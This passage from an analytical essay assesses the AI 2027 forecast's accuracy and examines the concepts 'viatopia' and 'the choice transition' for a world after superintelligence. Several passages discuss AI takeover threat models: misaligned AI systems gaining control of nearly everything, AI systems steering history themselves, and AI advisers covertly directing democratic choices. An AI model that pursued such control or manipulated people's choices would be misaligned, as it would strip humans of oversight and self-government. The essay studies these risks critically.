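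The authors used the score to adjust the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that speed, the same advance would take place about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected it between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

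In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with 75 as a central figure. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which were among the worst misses, so the new figure doesn't show that AI sped up. They also recorded two failures that are hard to express as a pace: China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the story, and a survey showed no rise in how much AI was on the public's mind.

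Comparing the speed of real events with the scenario's is meaningful only if events are following the scenario's path, and most readers care about whether they are. The predictions for 2025 covered revenue, test scores and unreliable AI assistants, and people who reject everything later in the scenario could have made similar ones. Other forecasters also made similar mistakes. In the survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses, respondents expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81, and they underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. The scenario's grade is good evidence that its authors understood the industry in 2025, but weak evidence about whether AI will improve itself rapidly and almost none about whether it will turn on people.

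The scenario can be useful even if it gets these things wrong. A company that improves its security after reading about the theft of OpenBrain's model will benefit if anyone tries to steal its models, whatever year superintelligence arrives. But a government that postponed a ten-year programme because the story ends in 2030 would be relying on that date being right.

### Scenarios in sets

Businesses have long used scenarios without expecting them to come true. In the early 1970s Pierre Wack and his colleagues at Royal Dutch Shell wrote several accounts of the future oil market, including some in which producing countries forced up the price. When the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–4, Shell's managers had already considered how they would respond. Wack later wrote that a scenario succeeds when it changes how managers see their business, so in Camp's terms he wanted to give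 them a new perspective rather than a new belief.

A scenario of this kind only has to be plausible, and planners write several so that nobody mistakes one for a forecast. They often take the two most important uncertainties and combine them into four futures. For AI, the uncertainties might be whether machines take over AI research by 2030 and whether the leading companies stay level with each other. Planners then test each policy in all four futures. Protecting models from theft helps in every one, while a long delay by a single company works only where that company is well ahead.

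The two endings of AI 2027 do not form such a set, because they are identical until the committee votes. They help a reader think about that vote but not about a world where AI takes another 20 years to automate research. The tabletop exercises come closer to being one. They begin in the scenario's April 2027, which AI Futures Project calls the last period that feels anywhere near a robust prediction, and the players decide what happens next. The AI obeys people in some runs but not others, and a few runs include a world war. The project also offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

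Aiming for accuracy still has the clear advantage that people can measure how wrong a forecast was. Nobody could have graded Wack's scenarios at 65 per cent, because a set that covers most possibilities can hardly be wrong. Kokotajlo and his colleagues risked being wrong, which planners usually avoid, and they have learned from their errors in public.

### When detail makes a story seem likelier

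Adding a detail to a story makes it less likely, because the detail might be false even if everything else is true. People often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though its event could not happen without the first group's event.

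An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that China steals a leading AI model by 2030. If it does, there is a 40 per cent chance that an employee leaks news of the theft. The American government might nationalise the model's developer whether or not either happens, but it is most likely to do so after both a theft and a leak.

| What happens first | Chance | Chance of nationalisation if so | Chance of both |
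|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and leak | 12% | 60% | 7.2% |
| Theft without a leak | 18% | 25% | 4.5% |
| No theft | 70% | 10% | 7.0% |
| Any of these | 100% | | 18.7% |

A reader should put the probability that the government will nationalise the company at 18.7 per cent, and the probability of the full story, in which the theft and the leak happen first, at 7.2 per cent. But by the time she reaches the nationalisation, she has accepted the theft and the leak, and given those events it has a 60 per cent chance. If she mistakes that 60 per cent for the probability of the whole story, she will overestimate it about eightfold.

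Critics of a scenario can make the opposite mistake. They can show that the story has only a 7.2 per cent chance and conclude that nationalisation is equally unlikely, when most of the probability of nationalisation comes from routes the story leaves out. Lifland makes a similar point about the biological weapon in AI 2027. He thinks that once everyone defers to misaligned AI systems that run everything, extinction is "overdetermined", and the weapon is just one way it could happen. Showing that such a weapon is improbable would not answer him. But all the routes to extinction he has in mind require AI systems whose goals conflict with people's and that have gained control of nearly everything. If that is very unlikely, the combined probability of these routes is also very low.

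## Names for where the transition should lead: viatopia and the choice transition

People learn what to avoid from extinction scenarios, but they also need something to aim for. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill complains that almost nobody has described a good society after superintelligence. Company leaders promise cures and wealth, but he expects AI to change far more than people's health and incomes. He calls his own answer "viatopia". In 2024, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas coined "the choice transition" for a shift from unplanned history to history that somebody deliberately steers.

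Nobody can refute a definition, but a new concept can still fail. It may describe nothing that exists, like phlogiston, which chemists once defined as the substance that things release when they burn. It can also hide a disputed value judgement, as "unnatural" often does. Or it can be no help with a decision, like "buy low, sell high", which is undeniably true but doesn't help an investor choose what to buy.

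### A place to pass through

MacAskill defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, even if people don't yet know what that future is. The name means "by way of this place". He compares it to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do, and to higher ground that lost travellers climb to look around. One version is the "long reflection", which he has promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. In it, people who are safe from catastrophe debate what the best society would be.

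Utopians, by contrast, design an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill thinks this is a mistake because past utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, mostly look dystopian now, and today's would probably come to look dystopian too. Other reformers fix the most urgent problems one at a time, with no overall destination. Karl Popper called this piecemeal engineering, and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls it protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but thinks it gives officials no way to rank many huge problems arriving at once, which would happen if AI compressed a century of progress into a decade.

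In a footnote he defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The 80 and 10 per cent in the table come from MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), where he says they are close to his views. The other figures are invented, and a catastrophe counts as zero.

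| Society | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value of the future if it does | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 80% | 10% | 8% | No |
| Today's, with no risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% | No |
| Today's, if great futures are easy to reach | 80% | 90% | 72% | Yes |
| Reckless | 55% | 100% | 55% | Yes |
| Safe but mediocre | 100% | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The last two rows don't fit the plain definition. The reckless society has a 45 per cent chance of destroying itself, and the mediocre one will never have a near-best future. For people who doubt that value can be measured, MacAskill also offers a version that requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That version excludes both societies and is closer to what most people would mean by "on track".

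The third row is a bigger problem for the framing. If great futures are easy to reach, the world may already be a viatopia, and MacAskill accepts that the idea would then not be very interesting. So viatopia matters only if most futures in which people survive fall far short of the best. Whether they do is partly a value judgement. Someone who thinks a world without poverty, disease or tyranny would be about as good as a world can get will reject the 10 per cent, regardless of any forecast.

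### Which priorities move up

MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things that rational people want whatever their other goals. He suggests that societies have such goods too, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to trade and avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also wants a viatopia to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

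On his figures, eliminating catastrophe would add 2 percentage points of value, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72. He doesn't clearly rank the second task first, though, because he is unsure how much anyone can do about it. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, the research nonprofit where he works, suggests preventing AI-assisted coups, delaying the settlement of space, slowing the intelligence explosion and giving new laws an expiry date. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, similarly began under interim agreements. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because they could renegotiate the terms later.

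MacAskill's sharpest disagreement with other people who fear extinction is about how widely to spread power. Some of them want very few actors, perhaps only one, to control dangerous AI. He wants to spread power widely because any single ruler would probably have the wrong values, and people who seize power tend to be worse than average.

MacAskill hopes that groups with different values would then trade. People who care about the Earth could look after it while people who want as many happy lives as possible settled other star systems, and both might get nearly everything they wanted. Trade would help less if two equal groups wanted to fill the universe with different kinds of happy life. Each could take half the universe, and filling it with a hybrid kind of life instead would be better only if both groups thought the hybrid more than half as good as their own ideal. He worries most about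 extortion. If people paid farmers to close factory farms, for example, somebody could threaten to open a worse one unless they were paid too.

In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked whether viatopia was "slightly vacuous". MacAskill answered that it is deliberately a framework for organising thought, but that it still changes the advice. For example, he would accept slower cures for disease in return for a lower risk of locking in a terrible future. Wiblin pointed out that a piecemeal reformer would also treat the risk that AI soon kills everyone as urgent. Viatopia and piecemeal reform probably differ most over dangers that a reformer might not notice in time, such as a bad but comfortable regime that nobody can remove.

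### Keeping options open

People usually have to close some options to preserve others, so the advice to keep options open is less neutral than it sounds. A ban on claiming asteroids protects a choice for later generations but takes one away from a company that could mine them now. A patient who dies before a delayed cure arrives has no options left. MacAskill also wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn, which is a kind of lock-in.

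He is aware of this, and he praises the US Constitutional Convention for locking in a procedure that let later generations change a great deal. But the constitution did not keep options open for everyone. The delegates also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and protected that clause from amendment, and slavery ended only after a civil war. Anyone who wants to keep options open therefore has to say which options and for whom, and people with different values will give different answers.

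Keeping options open can also require a dangerous amount of power. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country with a large lead in AI could slow down at the crucial time, but warns that plans with a single leader make autocracy more likely. Two of the priorities therefore conflict, and calling the goal "viatopia" doesn't settle which should come first.

The advice works best for decisions that can safely wait. Nobody needs to decide this decade who owns other stars, so a temporary rule does little harm and leaves time to learn. The advice works badly when waiting also does permanent harm, as with the cure.

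### Recognising a society that is on track

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogies suggest an answer, since people can often agree on the next step without agreeing on the destination. But parents know education helps because they have seen many teenagers grow up. Nobody has seen a society go through the arrival of superintelligence, so all the evidence for MacAskill's list comes from calmer times.

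Wei Dai, another commenter, doubted that people could agree on which arguments are better. He thought this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everyone to accept. Without one, an observer could hardly tell whether a society was adopting the best arguments or just the most persuasive ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter went further and called the hope for a useful consensus itself a form of utopianism.

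The concept did start one productive argument. A commenter called Simon proposed markets as a viatopia, with governments preventing monopolies and taxing harms. Ord replied that a market without failures guarantees only that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, which could still leave one person living splendidly and eight billion in misery. Simon agreed that redistribution would matter. Neither had to describe an ideal society, so in Yumuşak's terms viatopia worked as an agenda, even though they hadn't agreed on a test for it.

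A third commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested such a test. People with little preference between two city-states could accept a stipend to let a coin toss decide where they lived, and researchers could then compare their lives. This would show which society made people happier, but not which was on track for a near-best future centuries later. It is much easier to recognise a society that is off track, such as one where a dictator commands an army of loyal machines. Officials can therefore use viatopia more confidently to rule out policies than to choose among the rest.

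### From blind forces to deliberate choice

*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) begins by asking what would best have explained the world at different times. Ten billion years ago the best explanation would have been physics, ten million years ago evolution, and ten thousand years ago culture. Each produced the next without anyone foreseeing it. Humans can look ahead, but so far they have mostly done so for limited projects such as putting people on the moon. Markets, arms races and old institutions still produce large results that nobody chose. For example, many people's separate preferences for meat led to factory farms that many of them find repugnant.

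Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use "deliberate steering" to mean large-scale efforts to shape the world that are farsighted enough to anticipate new forces. The choice transition happens when such steering becomes strong enough to determine which new forces emerge, including those within the steering group itself. Evolution couldn't stop culture from overtaking it, but a steering group could block its successors and so might keep control permanently.

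They expect this to happen if an agent or coalition with enough power can foresee new forces, cares about the distant future and can coordinate. They think somebody will very likely meet these conditions eventually, but concede that the world might grow more complex faster than anyone learns to understand it.

AI could help by improving forecasts and by making agreements easier to reach. For example, two companies could let AI negotiators see their confidential information and strike a deal, then delete the negotiators. AI could also concentrate power, because a ruler with enough machines doesn't need workers' consent or deputies he can't fully trust. AI systems might steer the transition themselves. Or competition between AI-run businesses might become so intense that nobody could pursue anything except growth.

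This draws attention to some less familiar risks as well as an AI takeover. A government, an ideology or an immortal dictator could gain permanent control even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. C.S. Lewis raised a similar fear in *The Abolition of Man*, arguing that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleased would leave them weaker. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that a broad coalition can take control before any single actor does. They don't think this is feasible yet, so they favour developing AI that improves people's foresight and cooperation.

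### How permanent control could fail

The history of blind forces is simpler than the evidence supports. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say it makes little sense to explain dinosaurs in terms of physics, but the usual explanation for their extinction is an asteroid impact. Even if the whole history were wrong, a group that could foresee and block every rival force would still be just as important.

Permanence matters much more. One reader objected that nearly all the earlier forces are kinds of competition, so a steering group would have to control all competition for ever, even among its own ideas. People learn by trying things and keeping what works, so a civilisation that still wanted to improve would always leave room for something it had not chosen. If the reader is right, the concept may not refer to anything.

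The dispute depends on how likely a steering group is to lose control each century and whether that risk falls over time. If the risk stayed at 1 per cent per century, to use an invented figure, the group would have a 37 per cent chance of keeping control for 10,000 years and almost no chance of keeping it for a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about one in 14,000 per century. But if the group learned from its mistakes and halved the risk every century, starting from 1 per cent, it would have about a 98 per cent chance of never losing control. No ruler has steered a whole civilisation for long enough to show whether constant or falling risk is more realistic.

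Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say they are mainly describing the transition, not recommending it. Their vocabulary is less neutral, because "choice" sounds better than "blind". A takeover by an immortal dictator would still count as a choice transition, even though almost everyone would lose the power to choose.

It can also be hard to tell who is choosing. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI can give people the appearance of a meaningful choice while weakening their ability to make one. If voters approve whatever their AI advisers propose, a democracy might appear to be choosing its own direction, although the advisers, or the company that trained them, could be choosing it.

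This affects Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's advice, since the same AI tools could help a junta as well as a democracy. The advice therefore depends on the further claim that better coordination helps broad coalitions more than small groups. There is some reason to believe this, because a small group can already coordinate in person and gains less from better tools, though it could also get the tools first.

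### Whether a name has to catch on

*The Choice Transition* did not popularize its name. The essay's only comment on the Effective Altruism Forum was an automated summary. In a later LessWrong review, one of its two writers conceded that the concept did not seem to have been catchy, and thought the pair had done more to spread the general idea than the name. This writer was still very happy with the essay, partly because it had helped with later thinking about AI tools for forecasting and coordination.

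"Viatopia" has had more uptake than "the choice transition". Arel (2025) published *Viatopia and Buy-In*, which maps who might support a viatopia, two months before MacAskill published his main essay on the concept. MacAskill's essay drew more than a dozen comments on the same forum. But MacAskill has a large audience, and he had called getting closer to viatopia the key priority in the world. The difference in uptake may therefore be due more to him than to the concepts themselves.

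How widely a name is used is a fair measure of its success if its purpose is coordination, since people need to share the name for that, but it doesn't reliably show whether the framing improves anyone's thinking. "The AI race" has spread much further than "viatopia" or "the choice transition", including among people who rely on it for claims that the evidence doesn't support. A researcher could also read about the choice transition and start asking who will control the forces that AI creates, without ever using the phrase.

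It is harder to credit one essay with spreading the general idea. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas compare their concept with several others, including Bostrom's "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world, and Scott Alexander's "Moloch", destructive competition that nobody chose. People who worry in 2026 about permanent control may have got the idea from any of these, from Lewis or from the news.

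Researchers could test the concepts more directly by describing ten imaginary societies to people who use the word "viatopia" and asking which ones qualify. If the answers varied as widely as those of people who had never heard the word, its users would share little more than the word itself. Researchers could also give MacAskill's essay to one of two groups of analysts, then ask both groups to rank the same policies. A difference between their rankings would show that the concept can affect priorities, but not that it improves them.
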